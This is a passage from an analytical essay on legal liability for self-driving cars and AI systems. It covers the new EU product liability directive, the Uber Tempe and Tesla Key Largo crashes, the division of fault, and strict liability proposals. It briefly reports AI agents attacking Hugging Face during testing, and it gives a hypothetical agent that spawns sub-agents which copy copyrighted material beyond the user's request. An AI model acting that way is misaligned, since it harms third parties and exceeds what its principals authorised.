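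Her argument is the better one when she can name a specific precaution with few side effects. The risk-utility test compares the car with a safer version of itself, and Herbosch thinks the same activity done without AI should not be the only benchmark. The fleet's record matters much more if the proposed alternative is to take the cars off the road, because human drivers would then make many of the same trips.

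### The new European rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law, partly to address machines that learn. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products supplied on that day outside both the old and the new rules.

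Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. It only has to put the product into service, not sell it, so a robotaxi company would still be covered if it sold only rides.

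A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer expectations test, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. An otherwise defective product remains defective even if it carries a warning. Courts must take recalls into account, but a recall does not create a presumption of a defect. Nor is a product defective merely because a better version or an update appears later.

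Digital services that a product needs to work can count as its components if the manufacturer controls them. The directive gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system, and a weather feed that keeps robotaxis away from floods would probably qualify too. Internet access does not count, but a product that fails to stay safe when it loses its connection may be defective. That would matter to anyone injured because a robotaxi lost contact with remote staff during a power cut.

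### Learning and updates

When courts assess a product's safety, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. In the recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law, the European Parliament and Council wrote that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. They reasoned that people may legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour.

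This fits a household robot that learns a dangerous behaviour in its owner's kitchen. It fits a robotaxi less well if the car's policy stays fixed between updates, because the car learns nothing when it encounters its first flood. A claimant would then do better to rely on the general test and argue that the public is entitled to expect a taxi not to drive into deep water.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can send updates. Under these rules, Waymo could not have defended its August 2025 release by arguing that the cars were sound when they first went into service.

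An update, or an AI system's continued learning, can mean that an old product legally counts as a new one. Where product safety law sets no threshold for this, it happens if the change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. The ten-year limit on claims then starts again. Some robotaxis that entered service before December 2026 might therefore come under the new rules, though no court has yet considered this.

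### Easier proof

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must help them in several ways. Suppose a robotaxi in Hamburg drives into deep water and injures a passenger. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant records and, where proportionate, to present them in an understandable form. If the company refuses to disclose them, the court presumes that the car was defective.

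The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The passenger would argue that driving into a flood is just as obvious a malfunction, and the company would argue that a flood is not an ordinary circumstance.

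Another rule may help her more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect was likely, and the court will then presume it. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would then have to explain the system's policy, which may be difficult for the same reasons.

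### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Proving that it was itself unaware of the defect is not enough, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time.

The European defence is much harder to satisfy than the foreseeability test in negligence. The maker of the hospital robot that mistook its own light, reflected off a foil balloon, for a trolley might persuade a jury that no reasonable engineer would have thought of the balloon. Under the European defence, it would have to show that science offered no way to discover the problem, but anyone could have discovered it by testing the robot with a balloon in a corridor. A hazard that a fleet meets once in 100 billion miles is practically impossible to find by driving,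 but engineers may be able to reproduce it in an afternoon once somebody suggests it.

Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can learn to recognise every kind of novelty. Their theorem concerns what a system can learn from familiar examples, so engineers can still test a car in deep water. The manufacturer might cite the theorem in its defence, but doing so may hurt its case, because the theorem shows that researchers knew such failures would escape detection.

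An English decision under the old European rules suggests how a court might treat a general risk of this kind. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test for it. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. By analogy, a company that knows its policy will fail in some unfamiliar conditions could not defend itself by showing that it was unable to identify those conditions. The analogy is imperfect because the suppliers knew which disease the blood might carry, while a robotaxi company may know only that something will go wrong.

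A manufacturer could still rely on the defence for an undetected shift if the condition itself was new to science. For example, a new type of street lamp might interfere with lidar through a physical effect that no researcher has observed, causing a car to fail to detect a pedestrian. The manufacturer might escape liability for that first accident. The defence would be harder to establish for a second accident, because the recitals refer to knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a company that can send updates remains in control. The article itself is less clear, because it mentions the time of supply "or" the period of control, so a manufacturer might argue that it may choose the earlier date.

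Member states may also remove the defence, either by keeping existing exceptions or by creating new ones for specific categories of product, provided the new exceptions are proportionate and serve a public interest. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A robotaxi company could therefore use the defence in Germany but not in Finland.

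### National laws and the abandoned proposal

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. When Reed Smith surveyed the 27 member states in late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts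 must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove claims based on fault. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, already provides a full rulebook.

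The AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a right to compensation, and the new product liability directive leaves gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who should be responsible for harm that AI agents cause during testing, before anyone sells them. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, could not use it. If such an attack destroyed a person's own data, that person might have a claim, but would first have to show that the developer had put the experimental model into service.

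## Dividing fault between maker, operator and supervising human

A defective product may be only one of several causes of an accident. A designer may have overlooked a condition, a manager may have sent the machine into it anyway, and the person supervising the machine may have been looking at a phone. A court then has to decide how much each should pay.

At least five kinds of people may have had a chance to prevent an accident in a setting that the machine could not handle:

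| Person | What they usually know | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the system works and which tests it has passed | The policy, the fallback, and where the system will switch on |
| Data supplier | Where the data came from and how workers labelled them | The accuracy and range of the data, but not their use |
| Deploying company | Local roads, weather and past incidents | Where and when the machine runs, and who supervises it |
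| Supervising human | What is happening at that moment | Whether to intervene, if there is time |
| Injured person | Their own surroundings, but rarely how the system works | Their own movements |

One company can fill several of these roles. Uber designed its test cars, chose their routes and employed the people who supervised them. Tesla designs its cars, but its customers choose the routes and supervise the cars. That difference affected who paid after a fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019.

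### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her from then on:

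| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
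| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. When a classification lasted long enough, the software treated her as travelling along her lane like other traffic.

The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software could predict jaywalking from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

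The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the system could check the hazard or Vasquez, the supervisor, could take over, but no sound alerted her. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the braking limits Uber had set. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

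A rough calculation suggests what the delay cost. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from Herzberg, and the software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from the start of the emergency would have given an impact speed of

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 miles per hour. The true figure would have been higher, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber also limited how quickly they could do so.

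### What Uber and its operator knew

The software could not handle Herzberg's crossing, but Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers. Uber thus prepared its operators for a hazard that its software was not designed to handle, and relied on them to respond to it.

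Uber had removed other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

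Uber had reason to doubt that a lone operator would stay attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it checked footage from the cameras inside its cars infrequently. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

Those recordings show that she spent 34 per cent of her driving time on public roads, not counting stops, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone while the programme played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive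 driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

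### One conviction and one settlement

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame, arguing that the accident was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car.

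Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and no jury ever decided how to divide the fault. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a possible precedent on liability for self-driving cars.

A jury would have found it hard to divide fault by looking at causes alone. The accident would probably not have happened if Vasquez had watched the road, if Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on, or if Herzberg had used the crosswalk 380 feet away. Each was a cause in the ordinary legal sense, so a jury would also have had to compare how badly each party behaved. It might have considered how obvious the danger was to each party and how easily each could have avoided it.

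### Autopilot in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph in a 45 mph area and hit an SUV parked beyond the junction. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

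Autopilot was not meant for this kind of road. Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways with no stop signs or cross traffic, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, but the system would still switch on elsewhere. Tesla had therefore anticipated this kind of road, but warned drivers instead of blocking the feature.

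The car's software also detected McGee's habits. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot locked him out, but he could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had triggered 23 lockouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the car should have had a geofence to stop Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. One of their experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Another, the engineering professor Missy Cummings, testified that other carmakers already used geofences, as Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reported.

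Tesla blamed McGee, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports its appeal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have saved him from the consequences. It adds that the technologies the car lacked were not standard in the industry, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause crashes by making cars stop unnecessarily. It concludes that the car was reasonably safe when judged by the standards of 2019, as Florida law requires.

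The point about the accelerator answers the claim about automatic braking well, since drivers generally expect a car to obey the pedal, but it answers the claim about the geofence less well. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee might not have felt able to look away. He testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, and the trial judge, Beth Bloom, relied on that testimony when she let the case go to a jury, according to Stempel (2025). Nobody can be sure what he would have done without Autopilot, because people dropped phones in ordinary cars too.

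### How the jury divided the money

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued Benavides Leon's parents' pain and suffering at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the whole verdict as $329 million, which leaves $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation was

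33% × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

so it owed about $243 million in total.

In Florida each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share. McGee's share came to about $86 million, but he had already settled for an undisclosed sum. If he paid less than his share, as most private drivers would have to, the victims bear the difference. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, they could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement, and Tesla could have tried to recover the excess from him. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but divides damages for pain and suffering by share of fault.

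The division of fault would have mattered much less in Tempe, because an employer generally has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. Suppose a jury had valued the loss at $10 million and assigned 40 per cent of the fault to Uber's own decisions, 40 per cent to Vasquez and 20 per cent to Herzberg. Uber would have owed $8 million, covering its own share and Vasquez's. If Vasquez had been a customer supervising her own car, Uber would have owed only $4 million. A company that sells a machine for others to supervise can therefore shift much of the cost of failed supervision to people who may be unable to pay it.

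### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) responds that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and notes that the jury blamed mainly the driver. The jury's division of blame proves little, because the driver's recklessness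 would not excuse recklessness by Tesla.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, or $387 million, which is more than the jury awarded, if it counts the victims' whole loss.

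### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it may similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control over what it did, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

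The criminal cases in Tempe fit the first part of this description. Vasquez, who was in the car, was the only person convicted, although managers had decided to remove the second operator and switch off Volvo's automatic braking. The second part fits her less well, because she could have stopped the car at any time, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

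The prosecutor, quoted by NHPR, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Vasquez had accepted that job, trained for it for about three weeks and completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Other road users depended on her. If supervisors could always blame the machine, they would have little reason to supervise properly.

That reply shows that Vasquez was at fault, but not that Uber was blameless. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and that they get worse as the machine improves. Uber gave that task to Vasquez alone, at night, on a familiar loop, and rarely checked on her. Criminal law does not divide a fixed amount of blame, so prosecutors could convict Vasquez without clearing Uber. In a civil trial, the percentages of fault must add up to 100, and each point assigned to the supervisor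 may reduce what the company pays for its own decisions.

*Benavides* is evidence against a strong version of Elish's claim. The jury assigned most of the fault to the nearest human, but it also ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million. By contrast, in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, which may have made jurors more willing to hold Tesla partly responsible. Two well-known crashes cannot show how often blame falls on the wrong person.

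A fairer test of a supervisor's responsibility is whether she had the information, time and means to prevent the harm. Vasquez had all three. The remote staff who connected to the Cruise car in San Francisco in 2023 did not have time, because the car was already dragging a woman along the street. The worker in Michigan who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals is harder to judge, because blame depends partly on what the video showed and how long Waymo allowed for an answer.

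### Britain's rules for drivers and companies

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles some of these questions before an accident happens. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

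The user-in-charge, a person who could take over driving, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but not for matters such as insurance. The car can prompt the user to take over, but it must allow enough time and be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Once that time runs out, the user has a driver's responsibilities again.

This arrangement favours the user when the car encounters something its designers overlooked. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not issue a takeover request, so the user keeps the immunity. The company may face regulatory penalties, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime.

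The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both had to watch the road and so neither car would have counted as driving itself. It does address McGee's situation by making it an offence to market a car in terms likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim before fault is settled and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In June 2025 the UK government said it aimed to bring the whole Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into force in the second half of 2027.

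### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has taken a narrower approach. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If the hospital robot that reversed into a patient had done so in California, AB 316 would prevent its maker and the hospital from escaping liability by arguing that the robot decided to reverse on its own. Without that law, they might have argued that the robot's unexpected act broke the link between their own carelessness and the injury, as an independent person's act can.

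But AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The patient still has to prove her claim, and the defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The maker could call the balloon's reflection unforeseeable, or argue that the hospital should have kept balloons out of the corridor. The hospital could blame the maker for leaving out a rear sensor. AB 316 does not specify how to divide the fault between them.

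A defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the robot acted by itself, but may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Courts will have to decide whether the second argument is sometimes just the first in different words. Under a sensible reading, the defendant would have to explain why careful testing would not have revealed the danger, and could not rely only on the system's autonomy.

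A Florida law like AB 316 would probably not have changed the result in *Benavides*, because Tesla's main defence was that a human caused the crash, and AB 316 still allows that defence. The law may matter more for software agents, which often act when no human is involved closely enough to be blamed.

### Reading human fault from the machine

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to find the responsible people when a system's autonomy obscures their choices. A court would treat the system's goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care taken. The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. The AI would not become a legal person.

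In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool. A graph could show who gave the first agent the power to create others, and who could have limited what those agents copied.

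The Tempe crash offers a rough test of the idea. The safety features clearly reflect human choices, because people at Uber decided to delay braking and to switch off Volvo's system. But a court that inferred Uber's foresight from the software's predictions would underestimate what Uber foresaw. The software could not anticipate a jaywalker it had failed to classify as a pedestrian, although Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

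The opposite error would be to infer that developers knew of a danger because their system predicted it. A system may predict a danger that none of its developers considered, especially if it learned to make predictions from data. Its prediction would then show only that the information was available to the machine. In both situations, test records, training manuals and internal messages would be better evidence of what people knew.

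Mukherjee and Chang also cite the decision not to charge Uber as an example of liability falling on the nearest person, regardless of how much control that person had. Tempe is an awkward example because Vasquez had the means and the time to brake. Their graph would be more useful when several companies' agents work together and no human is watching, because a court might otherwise struggle to identify the people who could have prevented the harm.

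## Accidents that cannot be traced to anyone's error

Fault can be divided only if somebody was at fault. Vladeck separates accidents that result from human error, such as a bad design or a missing warning, from accidents that are "wholly untraceable and unattributable to the hand of man". He thinks settled product law can deal with the first group. He wants new rules for the second, though he concedes that it may prove to be "the null set", a class with no members.

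### Missing evidence and missing fault

Vladeck illustrates the second group by adapting a 1957 Louisiana case in which a woman hurried into the path of a car. In his version the car has no driver, and its designers have instructed it to avoid hitting a person at all costs. It could swerve into a brick wall, which its passengers would probably survive, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. All its parts are working, but it acted against its instructions.

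Engineers could still look for the cause. If the instruction was a written rule, some other part of the software overrode it, and they could search for the conflict as Waymo's engineers did after the school-bus incidents. If it was a heavy penalty during training, they could replay the scene with small changes to find what made the car brake gently. Vladeck himself expects that most accidents can be explained from the cars' records.

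Experience since 2014 mostly supports his view. The NTSB reconstructed what Uber's software did in Tempe to a tenth of a second, and Exponent explained why the Cruise car moved with a woman underneath it. But these accidents attracted investigators who had full access to the logs. A passenger who has one lawyer and no access to the logs may be unable to trace an accident that the company could explain in a week.

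An accident can also be fully explained without being anybody's fault. Suppose careful engineers choose a detector that misses 5 per cent of unfamiliar scenes, because any more sensitive setting would cause more crashes through needless stops. If one missed scene leads to a death, nobody has made a mistake, even though the log records exactly what happened.

Vladeck's second group therefore mixes accidents that nobody can explain with accidents that are nobody's fault. Better records should make the unexplained ones rarer. Blameless ones will probably continue, because no system that acts on uncertain information can be right every time. The proposals for new rules differ mainly in whether the victim of a blameless accident receives compensation.

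### Inferring a defect from the accident

Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The *Restatement* allows this inference if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. Vladeck's example is Toyota, which received about 60,000 complaints of cars accelerating by themselves. Engineers could not identify a specific defect, but in 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million to the claimants in one case. Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury claims.

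Toyota argued in a similar case that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The maker of a driverless car cannot make that argument, which strengthens the inference against the maker, but it may still have other explanations for an accident. Vladeck cites the case of a military cargo plane that crashed while on autopilot. The court found bad loading and a gust of wind an equally credible cause and rejected the claim against the autopilot's maker.

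The inference of a defect is weakest for the accidents that most concern Vladeck. He accepts that a strange, isolated failure would probably not support it, because nobody could call such a failure the ordinary result of a defect. He considers letting courts infer a defect anyway, even against compelling evidence that there was none. That would compensate the victim, but the court would have to find a defect it had good reason to think did not exist. It would be more honest to drop the defect requirement, which would also compensate the victim.

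### A malfunction rule for negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar inference for negligence claims, mainly those involving general-purpose AI models. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take her case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. A malfunction might be behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or a breach of a clear safety expectation. A taxi that drives into deep water would presumably breach such an expectation. In a stronger version of the rule, the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

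The proposal would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that much of the expertise is inside the leading AI companies, and that many outside experts once worked for them or need their cooperation. The rule would also cover systems that a company uses internally and never sells, such as the experimental models in the Hugging Face attack. Product liability may not cover such systems.

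Ramakrishnan calls an egregious malfunction a powerful indication of negligence. How powerful depends on how often careful companies have one. Suppose that one company in ten is careless, that all have fleets of equal size, and that careless companies have ten times as many malfunctions as careful ones. The probability that a given malfunction happened at a careless company is

(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%

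If careless companies have only twice as many malfunctions as careful ones, the figure is 18 per cent. The rule therefore suits failures that a careful company almost never has, and it matters that the company can rebut the inference with evidence of its precautions.

Some scholars worry that claimants who do not need to prove carelessness will stop looking for evidence of it, so the public will learn less about dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan replies that such evidence still raises the damages a jury is likely to award. Families suing OpenAI over suicides, for instance, have alleged in detail that it rushed its safety testing, though in one of those cases OpenAI responded that its testing was thorough.

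A company that persuades the jury it took reasonable care still wins under Ramakrishnan's rule, so the victim of a blameless accident gets nothing.

### Strict liability

Vladeck would compensate the victim through strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for failures that nobody can reasonably attribute to a car's manufacture or design. His first reason is fairness to people who did nothing wrong. He adds that makers can spread the cost through their prices, that less money would go to lawyers and experts, and that predictable liability may encourage innovation better than an unpredictable search for fault. His case does not rest on the cars being abnormally dangerous, since he expects them to be safer than the cars they replace.

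Vladeck's new rule may save less on lawyers than he hopes, because the parties could still argue about whether the car failed. In another of his examples, the industry standard is for cars to avoid anything they detect 15 feet away, but the sensors detect a pedestrian only at 12 feet and the car cannot stop in time. Vladeck thinks the pedestrian's claim would be uncertain under existing law. If the car had instead braked gently for no known reason, she would be entitled to compensation under his rule. Both sides would need experts to establish which had happened. Making the company pay for every collision would avoid this argument, but the company would then pay even when the pedestrian alone was at fault.

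*Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, makes a moral case for a similar rule. It argues that people owe each other human attention, which means noticing others, judging what they are likely to do and adapting in time. On this view, someone who delegates that attention to a thing incapable of it wrongs anyone the thing injures, even if delegating was reasonable. The article applies this argument to dynamite and driverless cars, but would keep negligence for driver-assistance systems because the driver can still pay attention.

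One objection is that a driverless car, unlike dynamite, notices people and adapts to them, perhaps better than a tired driver does. The theory would also give someone hit by a Waymo an easier claim than someone hit by a Tesla on Autopilot, even if the Waymo were the safer car. A defender could accept that result because the theory is about what people owe one another, not which machine injures fewer people.

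### Sharing the cost

If the manufacturer alone is strictly liable, it may have to pay for failures in sensors and software that other companies supplied. It could recover money from a supplier only by proving that the supplier's part was defective, which nobody can do if the accident is inexplicable. Vladeck would therefore adapt the doctrine of common enterprise liability, which US regulators use against groups of related companies engaged in fraud. Every company that helped to build the car would be liable for the whole loss, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

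This would protect the victim if the manufacturer went bankrupt and give suppliers a reason to improve their parts. But a small firm that supplied a $500 sensor might owe $10 million for an accident that had nothing to do with the sensor. Companies can already agree in their supply contracts how to share such losses, so the rule would matter most to companies that had not done so or whose partners could not pay.

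A compensation fund would spread the cost further. Vladeck mentions the US scheme for vaccine injuries, created in 1986, which taxes vaccine sales and compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. Families who find the offer inadequate can still sue. A robotaxi fund could charge by the mile. If injuries that were no one's fault happened once every 20 million miles and cost $1 million each on average, the charge would be 5 cents a mile.

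A flat charge gives companies no reason to improve, because a company that halves its injuries still pays 5 cents. Compulsory insurance can do better, since insurers can lower the premium for a company with a good record. But accidents are rare, so a good record may be luck. A company that drives 40 million miles should expect two such injuries, yet it has about a 14 per cent chance of having none.

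Vladeck's most radical suggestion is to make the car a legal person, so that victims could sue it and courts would no longer have to decide whose agent it was. The car would hold an insurance policy, with its makers, suppliers and owner perhaps sharing the cost, and a switch would disable it if the policy lapsed. The law already treats corporations as persons, and in 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum discussed doing the same for artificial intelligence.

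Making the car a legal person would add little to compulsory insurance, because the money would still come from people and companies. It could even hurt victims if they had to sue the car instead of its manufacturer. Suppose a car has a $5 million policy and causes $8 million of harm. Unless the car owns something else of value, $3 million goes unpaid, however rich the manufacturer is. If victims can also sue the manufacturer, there is little reason to make the car a person.

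### Care, activity and innovation

Negligence and strict liability should both lead a company that can pay its debts to adopt worthwhile precautions. They differ more in how they affect how much the company operates. Suppose a robotaxi cruising empty in search of passengers earns its company 30 cents a mile and, however carefully it drives, causes 40 cents of expected harm. Under negligence, the company pays for none of that harm and keeps the car cruising. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 cents a mile, so it stops the cruising.

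According to Ramakrishnan, Weil uses this reasoning to favour strict liability for advanced AI. Weil argues that a court cannot find carelessness if no known precaution would have prevented the failure. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless, and cites a judge in *Bolton v Stone* who said that cricket should not be played at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. This reply is convincing for a system that is plainly too dangerous to release, but less so for the empty robotaxi, because a court is unlikely to ask whether each mile was worth driving.

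Strict liability can also discourage useful activity. Suppose a robotaxi carrying a passenger causes 10 cents of expected harm a mile, while the human driver it replaces would have caused 25 cents. Expected harm falls by 15 cents a mile, but the company pays the 10 cents and receives nothing for preventing the driver's 25. If the trip earns only 8 cents a mile before liability, the company will not offer it. A company can predict its costs and still find them too high, even if Vladeck is right that predictable costs help innovation. The problem would shrink if human drivers also had to pay for all the harm they caused.

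The comparison changes again if an accident could bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes:

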